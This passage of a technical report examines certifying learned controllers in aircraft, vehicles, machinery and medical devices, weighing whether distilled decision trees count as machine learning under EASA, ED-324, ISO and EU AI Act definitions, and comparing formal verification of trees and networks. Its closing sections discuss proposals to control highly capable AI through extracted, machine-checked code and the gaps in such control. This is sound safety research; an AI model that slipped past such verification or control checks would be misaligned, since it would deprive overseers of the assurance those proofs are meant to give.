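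Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, starts to fill this gap. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge), and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The comment period closed on 12 August. Issue 03 is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan, but it is still a proposal.

The industry is writing its own standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. Slides from the two bodies, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first issue that is limited to supervised learning, to models that stay fixed in service, and to level C and below. The first SAE ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. The two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31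 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target of June 2027.

The US FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained models that don't change in service, because those regulations set safety requirements without prescribing the technology. It considers the existing software guidance inadequate for such models and is working out the details project by project, starting with less critical functions. In 2024, it thought harmonised methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report, still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

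A manufacturer that wants to fly a network trained by reinforcement learning has no finished standard to follow and must negotiate with the certification authority. A manufacturer that ships a surrogate instead can follow DO-178C and its supplements now, if the authority accepts the surrogate as conventional software.

### The evidence for options A and B

Option B needs nearly all the evidence that option A does, because its fallback is also a verified program at the function's full assurance level, though that program may be simpler. The manufacturer also has to provide evidence for the monitor, the switching and the network. The table lists the main evidence for each option.

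| Evidence | Option A: surrogate | Option B: monitor and fallback | Option B: network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | that of the function | that of the function | possibly lower, if the safety assessment supports it |
| Requirements | safety and performance, with reasons for the thresholds | safe bounds, handover threshold and recovery time | performance within the operational design domain |
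| Safety proof | surrogate in closed loop with the environment model | fallback in closed loop, and the rule for accepting the network's actions | none, if the monitor and fallback cover every operating point |
| Traceability | each branch to a requirement | each part of the code to a requirement | model version to its data and training |
| Tests | every branch, abnormal inputs, target computer | the same, plus handovers and late or invalid network output | independent data and a bound on performance with new inputs |
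| Tools | qualify the solver or a proof checker | qualify the solver or a proof checker | identify the training environment, and qualify it if the evidence relies on it |
| Deployed software | compiled code matches the verified surrogate | compiled code matches the design, and network faults can't corrupt it | inference model behaves like the trained model |
| Independence | no separate network to consider | no unacceptable faults in common with the network | no unacceptable faults in common with the fallback |
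| After an update | new proof and tests | little new work if the bounds and fallback stay the same | new assurance for each version |
| Main guidance | DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 | the same, plus ASTM F3269 | draft ED-324, EASA's proposals and FAA issue papers |

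## Do the rules for machine learning still apply once the network is gone?

A manufacturer that ships a distilled decision tree can rely on DO-178C alone only if the authority accepts the tree as conventional software. Other industries also have general software rules and newer rules for machine learning, so they face the same question. Whether the machine learning rules cover the tree depends on how those rules define machine learning, and the definitions use two different tests.

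Under a product test, software counts as machine learning if the shipped version has certain features, such as weights that nobody can interpret or behaviour that changes in service. Under an origin test, it counts as machine learning if an algorithm set its parameters from data during development, whatever features the shipped version has.

A neural network usually counts as machine learning under both a product test, which classifies software by what it is, and an origin test, which classifies it by how it was made. A hand-written program usually counts under neither. A distilled tree can pass as ordinary software under a product test, because it is a fixed list of comparisons that a person can read. Under an origin test it is machine learning, because an algorithm chose those comparisons from data. Distillation is itself a form of learning, so discarding the network doesn't change this.

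### A tree with 200 comparisons

Suppose engineers train a network by reinforcement learning to limit a vehicle's speed near obstacles. They distil it into a tree with 200 decision nodes, each with one comparison, and 201 leaves, each with one speed limit. They freeze the tree, prove it safe in closed loop with a model of the vehicle, and translate it into if-statements that will run on the vehicle instead of the network. Reviewers check every line of the code against the tree, and testers run at least one test for each leaf.

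Suppose another team writes the same 200 comparisons by hand, and the compiled program is identical to the first. The two programs fall in the same category under a product test but in different categories under an origin test, even though nobody could tell which is which by inspecting the software.

The reason is that the other team can probably explain why it chose each threshold, while the engineers who distilled the tree have only the training record and whatever justification they add later. Checking the tree line by line doesn't change where its thresholds came from.

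### Aviation definitions

EASA defines an AI-based system by the techniques developers used to make it. It defines a machine-learning model as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs", with parameters that come from training. The tree's thresholds and speed limits are such parameters. Freezing the tree doesn't take it outside these definitions, because EASA's glossary includes offline learning, in which the model does not change after development.

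Other sources use the term "machine-learning model" in the same way. The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines it as a program trained with a machine-learning algorithm. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* recommends decision trees as machine-learning models that may be more suitable than networks when verification matters. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA's demand for explainability may lead applicants to choose more interpretable designs or to extract rules from a network. They treat interpretability as a way to meet the machine-learning guidance, not to avoid it.

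Other arguments favor treating the tree as conventional software. EASA says that it is not targeting rule-based algorithms it has already certified, and that it will define a boundary for each type of AI. It also says that machine-learning models are harder to verify than rule-based software because they are opaque, but a tree of 200 comparisons is hardly opaque.

The draft industry standard, ED-324, separates "traditional" items without machine learning from machine-learning constituents, each a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need. SAE International and EUROCAE give two reasons for the separation: people can't directly understand a complex model's design, and they can't trace its machine-developed low-level design to what the function needs to do. The tree avoids the first problem but not the second. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the group drafting the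 standard, also describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. The tree always gives the same output for the same input, but so does a frozen network if its arithmetic is consistent.

The wording of the definitions therefore favours classifying the tree as machine learning, although the reasons for having special rules only partly apply. This classification would keep the tree out of level A functions, where it could be used as conventional software, because both EASA's initial policy and the draft ED-324 limit machine learning to level C. A manufacturer could meet every DO-178C objective for level A and still be refused.

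The first issue of the draft standard covers only supervised learning, so it excludes the network but could cover the tree, which engineers trained on states labelled with the network's actions. EASA expects labels to be correct, but it isn't obvious what "correct" means here, because a label can record the network's action accurately even if that action is unsafe. Checking the labels would show only that the tree was trained on the network's actual actions, so the manufacturer would still need the closed-loop proof.

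It also matters which model the applicant calls the trained model. If it is the network, and the tree is only its inference model, the applicant has to show that the tree behaves as well as the network, which is difficult for an approximate copy. It makes more sense to call the tree the trained model and the network the source of its labels, because the applicant can then judge the tree against the requirements instead of against the network.

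### Symbolic programs

If a manufacturer distills the network into a short program instead of a tree to avoid the machine-learning category, the program might still count as symbolic, or knowledge-based, AI, which EASA is adding to its guidance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes this kind of AI as drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, and includes expert systems, search methods and inductive programming. Inductive programming means generating programs from examples, which is close to what Verma and colleagues did with their racing controllers.

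The finished program, however, only evaluates a formula or a few conditions, without drawing inferences from a knowledge base. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, reports that EASA distinguishes knowledge-based AI from traditional programs whose rules people write by hand and can trace. A distilled program fits neither description, because it has no reasoning engine and nobody wrote its rules by hand. An authority that looks at its origin would probably treat it as machine learning, like the tree.

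The proposed EU aviation rules don't yet cover this category. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules will start with supervised and unsupervised learning and later extend to reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems.

In the United States, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The tree would be learned AI if it counts as AI at all. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025) describes machine learning as capturing useful information from data and turning it into rules for later use. This description fits distillation very well, but Pham, a specialist at the FAA, presents it as an engineering view, not as policy. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) doesn't settle whether the tree counts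 as AI either, because it is a taxonomy of AI terms for aviation and expressly provides no guidance or objectives.

The classification is therefore still open in aviation. An applicant should agree on it with the authority before choosing an architecture that depends on it.

### Industrial safety: AI in the product and AI in development

Factories and industrial machines often follow IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers the use of AI in such systems. It sets no requirements, but it addresses the distinction between what a component is and how it was made more directly than the aviation texts do.

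The report sorts uses of AI into levels by where the AI is and what it can affect. The table gives illustrative examples for a warehouse truck.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | a network limits the truck's speed |
| A2 | part of the safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically | a network helps to diagnose sensor faults |
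| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | engineers distil a network into a speed controller |
| B2 | used only in development, for a function that can't make decisions automatically | a network helps engineers design a diagnostic display |
| C | not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | a route planner sends the truck near people more often |
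| D | not part of the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it | a network on another computer forecasts orders |

Separately, the report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods that make up for what is missing.
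- Class III: the existing standards aren't enough, and no known set of methods makes up for it.

The network in the example is at level B1, because engineers use it only during development. It is less clear whether the tree counts as AI. If it does, it is at level A1, because it limits the truck's speed automatically, but it is probably in Class I, because engineers can review the comparisons, test every leaf and analyse the code with ordinary methods. If it doesn't, it is software under IEC 61508. Engineers would use much the same standards in both cases, so whether the tree counts as AI matters less here than in aviation.

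Existing standards still apply to the development tools. The distillation program falls into the IEC 61508 category for tools whose output can contribute to the executable code, so the manufacturer has to assess how much it relies on the program and how the program could fail. As in aviation, a full check of the finished tree, including the closed-loop proof, is a strong safeguard against a faulty distillation program.

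The successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The distinction between levels A1 and B1 would matter more in a document that sets requirements than in one that only gives information.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Developers start from safety goals, derive software requirements from them and verify that the software meets those requirements. Laflamme and colleagues converted their gear-shifting networks into tables because the standard doesn't cover machine learning, so they were in effect relying on a product test.

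ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety-related AI in road vehicles, mainly machine learning. It addresses errors caused by a model's output not being good enough, even when the software runs as intended. It also includes guidance on data sets, building a safety argument and monitoring the AI after the car goes on sale. It supplements ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI elements in the vehicle and those outside it that can affect its safety. It gives no specific guidance for software tools that use AI methods, so a network that stays in the laboratory falls largely under ISO 26262's rules on tools. Under those rules, whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether a fault in it could cause or hide an error in the product, and on how likely engineers are to notice. If they are very likely to notice, the tool needs no qualification. Engineers who prove properties of the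 finished tree and test it have a good case that they would notice such an error.

It is less certain whether the tree is an AI element. An assessor could apply ISO/PAS 8800 because an algorithm learned the thresholds, or could consider only the finished tree and treat it as an ordinary software unit. ISO 26262 applies in both cases, so the only dispute is whether the additional work under ISO/PAS 8800 is required.

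Some of that work makes sense even for an ordinary software unit. If the tree allows too high a speed on wet roads because the vehicle model doesn't include them, the code has no fault, but the car may still hit something. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, covers such problems whether or not the function uses AI.

### The EU's definition of an AI system

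The EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so freezing the tree doesn't take it outside the definition.

Whether the tree meets the Act's definition depends largely on how it was made. The definition uses the word "infers", and under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, inference also includes the building phase, in which developers use techniques such as machine learning to derive a model from data. On a narrower reading, the tree infers nothing, because it only follows its comparisons. The preamble's exclusion for systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" doesn't cover the tree, because an algorithm defined its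 rules.

The Commission also excludes some simple systems, including basic data processing, classical heuristics that don't learn from data, and simple predictions such as forecasts based on past averages. A tree with 200 comparisons probably counts as an AI system, because a controller that imitates a reinforcement-learning network is much more complex than an average, though a manufacturer might argue that the tree is just as simple. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation.

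Engineers could try to turn the tree into a human design by replacing each learned threshold with one they can justify. A truck that travels at 4 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. Training might have set the corresponding threshold at 4.37 metres. An engineer who requires a margin of half a metre would choose 4.5 metres instead and could explain why. Replacing every threshold this way would strengthen the claim that people defined the rules, but it would still be hard to claim that they did so "solely" if training had chosen and ordered the comparisons.

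### When the AI Act's high-risk duties apply

Few duties apply to a system just because it is AI. The demanding ones apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. In the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product law also requires an independent body to assess conformity.

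The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For aircraft, the duties apply through aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, gives the AI Act's high-risk requirements as the reason for the new rules. The Act treats road vehicles similarly. A manufacturer in either sector therefore has to watch how that sector's rules define "AI system", since a broad definition could cover the distilled tree.

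### Machinery and self-evolving behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine and perform safety functions.

This wording combines the two tests. "Using machine learning approaches" is about origin, and the tree probably meets that condition. "Self-evolving behaviour" sounds like a feature of the product, and a frozen tree doesn't have it. On this plain reading, the truck's speed controller is outside the category. The plain reading is more convincing than a broader one that also counts evolution during training, because the Regulation elsewhere requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour after sale.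 However, the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so the manufacturer can't rule out the broader reading.

How "self-evolving" is interpreted can also affect the tree's status under the AI Act. Under the 2024 text, a safety component is high-risk only if the product needs an independent assessment. If the tree isn't self-evolving and nothing else about the truck requires such an assessment, the tree could be an AI system without being a high-risk one. If the broader reading prevails, the tree faces stricter requirements under both laws. A manufacturer should check this reasoning against the amended Act, which also changed the timetable.

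### Medical devices

A fixed tree could also control a medical device, such as an insulin pump. In a 2019 discussion paper about changes to AI-based medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration called an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. It gave look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers as examples. It also said that the AI-based devices it had approved until then typically used locked algorithms, so freezing a model doesn't by itself exempt it from the agency's AI policies.

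The list doesn't prove that every decision tree is AI, since a doctor could write one by hand. But a distilled tree comes from a trained network, so the agency has a reason to look at the training data, particularly if some groups of patients are missing from it. A readable tree may still set doses badly for children if the simulator modelled only adults. In the EU, a device with such a tree could also come under the AI Act's high-risk rules if its risk class requires an independent assessment.

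### Duties that apply under either classification

A manufacturer that persuades the regulator to classify the tree as conventional software still has to describe the conditions in which the tree works. For machine learning, this description is the operational design domain, which EASA expects to include the range and distribution of the operating conditions. For conventional software, the same information appears in the requirements and in the assumptions behind the proof. The tree itself gives no warning outside those conditions, because every input leads to some leaf.

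The duties concerning training data depend more on how the tree is classified. If it counts as machine learning, the manufacturer has to show that the data are suitable and record how it used them to produce each version of the model. If it counts as conventional software, the manufacturer may have no separate duty to assess the data, though engineers may still need them to justify thresholds that the safety proof does not determine.

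Engineers also have to validate the vehicle model and test the compiled code, whether or not the law calls the tree AI.

The manufacturer should therefore keep the network, the training data and the settings of the distillation program, even if it expects the authority to accept the tree as ordinary software. An authority may later apply an origin test, or an accident investigator may want to know why the tree output a particular speed. Storing this material costs little, and it may be impossible to reconstruct years later.

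## How complex a system can be verified, as a surrogate or as a network?

The manufacturer needs a safety proof whether or not the law treats a distilled tree as machine learning, and no existing tool can find one for a complex enough system. The limit on complexity is different for trees and for networks, and tools for verifying networks have improved quickly.

### What theory rules out

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves two limits that apply to any verifier. Both hold even in the simplest environments, where the action alone determines how the state changes, as in x′ = x + u.

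Without a time limit, the safety question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every tree. This is because a tree can imitate any computer program. Suppose the state consists of two unbounded counters and a line number. The tree's comparisons check the line number and whether a counter is zero, and its actions add one to a counter or subtract one from it and move to another line. Two such counters are enough to carry out any computation. Deciding whether the system ever becomes unsafe is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in general.

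With a fixed number of steps, the question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

These results mean that any verifier will fail or run out of time on some trees. Engineers can still prove a particular tree safe, as Bastani and colleagues did for toy Pong with no time limit. The results also give no reason to prefer a network, because Schilling and colleagues point out that systems controlled by neural networks can imitate any computer program too.

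### Following a tree through continuous time

Most of the proofs described so far check the state only at the end of each time step, so they can miss a brief violation between steps. A ball thrown upwards at 5 metres per second returns to its starting height after about one second, so a check once a second would miss that it rose more than a metre.

Schilling and colleagues built the first verifier that covers the time between a tree's decisions. It works with whole sets of states:

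1. Enclose the current set of states in a box and send the box down the tree. If every state in the box gives the same answer to a comparison, the box follows that branch. Otherwise, cut the box in two at the threshold and send each part down its own branch.
2. At each leaf, apply the leaf's action for one control period. Compute a polynomial with an error margin that encloses every state the system could pass through during that period.
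3. Check that this enclosure contains no unsafe state, then repeat from the states at the end of the period.

If a new set lies entirely inside the sets already explored, exploring it further can't reveal any new states. When this is true of every remaining set, the proof holds for unlimited time.

The hardest example was a simulated quadrotor drone that has to stay inside a corridor for 30 control periods. It has six state variables, and its tree has 177 nodes, of which 89 are leaves. In the worst case, the verifier would split every set into 89 parts in every period and end up with more than 10⁵⁸ sets. In practice, a set usually falls within one branch, or within several branches that have the same action. The paper gives the proof time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. To verify the network that the tree imitates, an earlier team had to divide the starting states into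 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. That comparison is out of date because network verifiers have become much faster.

The other trees had only five to nine nodes. One of them balances a pole on a cart. Its proof has no time limit and uses the nonlinear equations, whereas the cart-pole safety proof by Bastani and colleagues covered ten steps of a linear model. But Schilling and colleagues couldn't verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down. They found that the size of the tree matters less than how often the sets of states straddle its thresholds. Swinging the pole up probably causes more straddling, because the pole passes through many angles and speeds.

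Networks have an advantage over trees here because a network with a continuous output usually chooses similar actions in similar states, which tends to keep a set of states together. A tree can choose opposite actions on either side of a threshold and so split the set.

Trees do better when the network also has to pick from a list of actions. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues tested ensembles of trees whose outputs are added together, on tasks that included an Airbus logistics problem in which aircraft parts move between transport planes, storage racks and a factory. Their verifier groups states by which conditions they satisfy, then finds which groups the policy can move between. If no route leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If the verifier finds a route that no real run could follow,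 it adds conditions and tries again. The trees were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the networks they copied, and performed about as well.

### Why trees grow with the number of inputs

A tree that compares one variable at a time can only have boundaries parallel to the axes. If the right action changes where x + y = 0, the tree has to approximate that diagonal line with a staircase. Ten steps may be enough for two variables. With six variables, the boundary is a five-dimensional surface, and the same resolution in each direction takes about 10⁵ pieces. With 12 variables, it takes about 10¹¹. A real tree needs fewer pieces because it can leave out irrelevant variables and states that never occur, but it can't leave out any variables if they all matter everywhere.

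Yes-or-no inputs can cause the same growth. For example, a robot might have two sensors at each of ten positions and have to stop if both sensors at any position detect an obstacle. This rule is short, but a tree that checks the positions in turn needs one copy of the remaining checks for when the first sensor is off and another for when only the second is off. The number of comparisons therefore roughly doubles with each position and reaches 2,046. A decision diagram of the kind that Boniol and colleagues used for collision avoidance stores the repeated checks once and needs 20 comparisons. Jain and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write the conditions for allowed actions as a single tree, and avoided it by adding extra variables.

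Controllers that take camera images as input are much harder to verify. Even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs. A controller can't locate a ball from a single pixel, and if the ball moves slightly, different pixels become dark, so a tree that compares individual pixels would need separate branches for a huge number of images. The proof would also need an environment model that predicts the next image, including lighting and shadows. Most surrogates therefore read named state variables such as position and speed, and rely on other software to extract these from any camera images.

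### How a verifier handles a network directly

Most current verifiers for networks use a method called bound propagation. Suppose a network computes u = −0.5x for the system x′ = x + u, with x between −1 and 1. A crude verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity would bound u between −0.5 and 0.5, add the ranges of x and u, and get a range for x′ of −1.5 to 1.5, which includes unsafe states. Bound propagation instead records how each quantity depends on the input. Since x + u = 0.5x, it bounds x′ between −0.5 and 0.5, which shows that the step is safe.

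A real network is nonlinear because of its neurons. The usual type, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. For an input z between −1 and 1, the verifier can enclose the output between the straight lines 0 and 0.5z + 0.5. The enclosure is loose around z = 0, where the upper line gives 0.5 but the true output is 0. If this makes the final bound too loose, the verifier splits the problem at z = 0, a method called branch and bound. The neuron is exactly linear in each half, so this looseness disappears.

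*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use this method for control. The verifier can process tens of thousands of small regions at once on a graphics processor. It came first in the 2026 competition for checking networks in isolation (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

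The tool can also prove a closed-loop property with no time limit. Engineers choose a box of states, a function V that measures how far the system is from its goal, and a limit ρ. The tool then checks that from every state in the box where V is below ρ, the next state is still in the box and has a lower V, apart from a small tolerance near the goal. If the check succeeds, the states it checked form an inductive invariant, as in the proofs for surrogates. V can also be a network, and engineers can train it together with the controller, adding any counterexample the verifier finds to the training data.

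### What tools can prove about closed loops in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that tests whether verifiers can settle 12 standard closed-loop problems. The table shows results for CORA, one of the four participating tools.

| System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
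| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 100 | 5 s | proved in 3 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | proved in 8 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 192 | 5 s | proved in 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | proved in 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | proved in 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | undecided |

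The quadrotor result doesn't necessarily contradict Akinwande and colleagues, who found that no tool in their comparison, including CORA, could settle this problem. They tested a version that moves in time steps of a tenth of a second, while the competition version moves continuously. The two systems behave differently, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The quadrotor has 12 and the docking spacecraft only four, but the spacecraft can start anywhere in a square 36 metres across, with a wide range of speeds, and the proof has to cover 40 decisions by a larger network. CORA's enclosure of the spacecraft's possible states grew too large to be useful, although the simulated runs looked stable. On the cart-pole problem, CORA succeeded only after its users reduced the range of each starting variable to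 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

How a network is trained also affects how long it takes to verify. The two obstacle-avoiding robots have networks of the same size, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single states, which made its proof about 180 times faster. An engineer whose network is too hard to verify can therefore try retraining it before replacing it with a tree.

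Verification tools are also improving quickly. On a problem with a cart and a rotating weight, two older verifiers took 562 and 984 seconds, and the one that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026 took 0.7 seconds. It treats the network and the physical system as one calculation over all the time steps, so it can split whichever part makes the bound loose.

Even so, these networks have a few hundred neurons, and most of the proofs cover a few seconds from a small set of starting states. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check only one pass through the network. Sirman and colleagues put the limit for Marabou, the verifier they use, at 68 million nodes. The closed loop makes the problem hard because errors accumulate over many steps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that tools can express as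 current challenges for networks. For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, it also lists the difficulty of building a correct and useful model of the environment.

### The antibiotic controller

The vancomycin study by Sirman and colleagues avoids the accumulation of errors by reducing an unlimited number of doses to a question about one. Every 12 hours, the network reads the drug concentration in the patient's blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. In the model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration by at most

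D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)), where t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

Here kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, V is the volume in which the drug spreads, and t is the time until the concentration peaks. For a given patient, everything except the dose D is fixed, so the peak concentration is proportional to D.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. The concentration added by a dose then peaks after about 2.6 hours, at 0.0155 milligrams per litre for each milligram given. If the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the patient is already at 8, the dose may add at most 12, so the largest safe dose is about 775 milligrams.

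Checking this condition at each dose is enough because all earlier doses have passed their peaks by the time the network gives a new one, so the concentration they cause can only fall. Marabou checks the condition on the network, and Rocq verifies the rest.

The two tools have to work from the same condition. The researchers wrote it once, in clinical units, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both tools and includes the rescaling of the network's inputs. This closes what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap.

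Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the proof. Marabou also couldn't handle the condition exactly as written, so the researchers required the network to give almost no drug when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and treated that tiny dose as zero. The check also uses one patient's constants, so it has to be rerun for a patient whose body handles the drug differently.

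Nobody has tested whether the network treats infections well. Its training data came from a simulation of 50 patients under a simple dosing rule, and Sirman and colleagues say they didn't evaluate its dosing. Verifying the safety property doesn't show that the treatment works, because a controller that never gave any drug would satisfy that property. The study shows that engineers can verify a useful type of network for unlimited time, but it doesn't show that this network is ready for a hospital.

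### When a direct proof makes the surrogate unnecessary

A surrogate's main advantage is that engineers can prove it safe. If they can prove the same property for the network, with the same environment model, starting states and length of time, the surrogate loses this advantage, and replacing the network only risks losing performance. The dosing network meets this condition within its model of the body. The competition's quadrotor controller meets it only if the product needs a proof for no more than five seconds of flight from a small set of starting states.

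The network still has the practical disadvantages described earlier. Its rounding is harder to analyse, and nobody can trace its weights to requirements, so an aviation authority wouldn't treat it as conventional software even with a proof.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches by distilling a large network into one small enough to verify. Kohler and colleagues found that a tiny network was the best surrogate for the lunar lander. A small network may be a better choice than a tree when there are many continuous inputs, because it can represent a diagonal boundary with a single neuron, while a tree has to approximate it with a series of axis-aligned splits.

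### Extracting verified code from far more capable AI

Some researchers want to apply option A to AI systems much more powerful than any controller discussed here. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that people can safely control AI with general human-level abilities or beyond only if it provably meets requirements that people have written. One part of their plan resembles distillation:

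1. Train a neural network to perform a task.
2. Use AI to work out what the network has learned, and rewrite it as ordinary code.
3. Use AI to find a proof that the code meets the requirements.
4. Check the proof with a small, trusted program, and run only the code.

The plan relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. People wouldn't need to trust or understand the AI that wrote the code and the proof, because the checker would reject any invalid proof. They would still have to trust the checker, the requirements and the hardware.

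Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the second step in *Opening the AI Black Box*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory between items, on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Their program simplified each network, tried to express its memory as whole numbers or bits, and searched for short formulas that describe how the memory and output change. It produced correct Python code for 32 tasks. The language model GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks without looking inside a network, solved 30. The program solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, so the two methods together solved 43.

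Binary addition shows what extraction can achieve. A network that adds two binary numbers from right to left only has to store whether to carry a 1. If a and b are the current digits and c is the carry, the output digit is 1 when a + b + c is odd, and the next carry is 1 when a + b + c is at least 2. Checking all eight combinations of a, b and c proves that the extracted code adds numbers of any length correctly, which testing could not prove for the network.

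Later work has mostly asked language models to write verified code directly, without starting from a network. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. AI has since become much better at writing proofs. But verifying a controller also requires an environment model and a suitable invariant, and people supplied both in the dosing study. If AI could find the invariant as well, engineers could obtain a verified controller without distilling one from a network.

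### Missing specifications

For a pendulum, the safety property is a range of angles and speeds. For a general-purpose AI, people might want a rule such as "don't help anyone cause serious harm", which nobody knows how to write as a set of unsafe states. Even for collision avoidance, a much narrower task, the safety properties experts wrote disagreed with the reference tables.

Supporters can reply that many useful requirements are precise. For example, a proof can show that a program never reads another user's files or never sends a payment without valid authorisation. AI could also help draft requirements, which are usually shorter than the code and so easier for people to review. Such properties are worth verifying now, but a system could satisfy all of them and still give a patient bad advice. The claim that people can control a very capable AI through proofs depends on the broad requirements,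 which are the hardest to write.

### Missing models of the world

A proof about physical harm also needs a model of everything relevant that the system can affect. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof is about symbols and that the real world is too complex to model accurately enough for strong guarantees. Even the dosing study treats the body as a single container of fluid, because more accurate models are harder to verify. Verifying an AI that designs drugs would require a model of how unfamiliar molecules affect living cells, and verifying one that advises a government would require a model of how people react.

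One reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes modelling the uncertainty too and proving a bound on the probability of harm. Zhu and colleagues did something similar when they proved their programs safe for every disturbance up to a limit. But somebody has to justify the limit or the probabilities with data, and data about rare disasters are scarce. The method is more convincing for systems whose effects stay inside a computer, because their models can be exact, as the model of toy Pong was.

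### Skills with no compact program

The tasks that Michaud and colleagues chose have short algorithms, and the method still failed on half of them. There may be no short algorithm for recognising a face or understanding a joke. A network may have learned millions of small regularities, and code that listed them all would be as hard to understand as the network. If the extraction kept only the simple part, the code would be less capable, and its owner would be tempted to run the network instead.

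A long program can still be verified. A computer could check the huge decision-diagram program for collision avoidance because the tables specified the right answer for each of a finite number of inputs. No such table exists for jokes or faces, so the lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle there than the size of the code.

Another reply is that the skill often doesn't need a proof. It can be very hard to find a route through a city that meets a delivery deadline, but a short program can check whether a proposed route uses only open roads and arrives on time. An unverified network could propose routes, and verified code could reject the bad ones. This avoids extracting the skill, but it keeps the network in the product, so it is a form of option B. It also works only where a bad answer is easy to recognise, and a short program can't check whether a medical diagnosis is correct.
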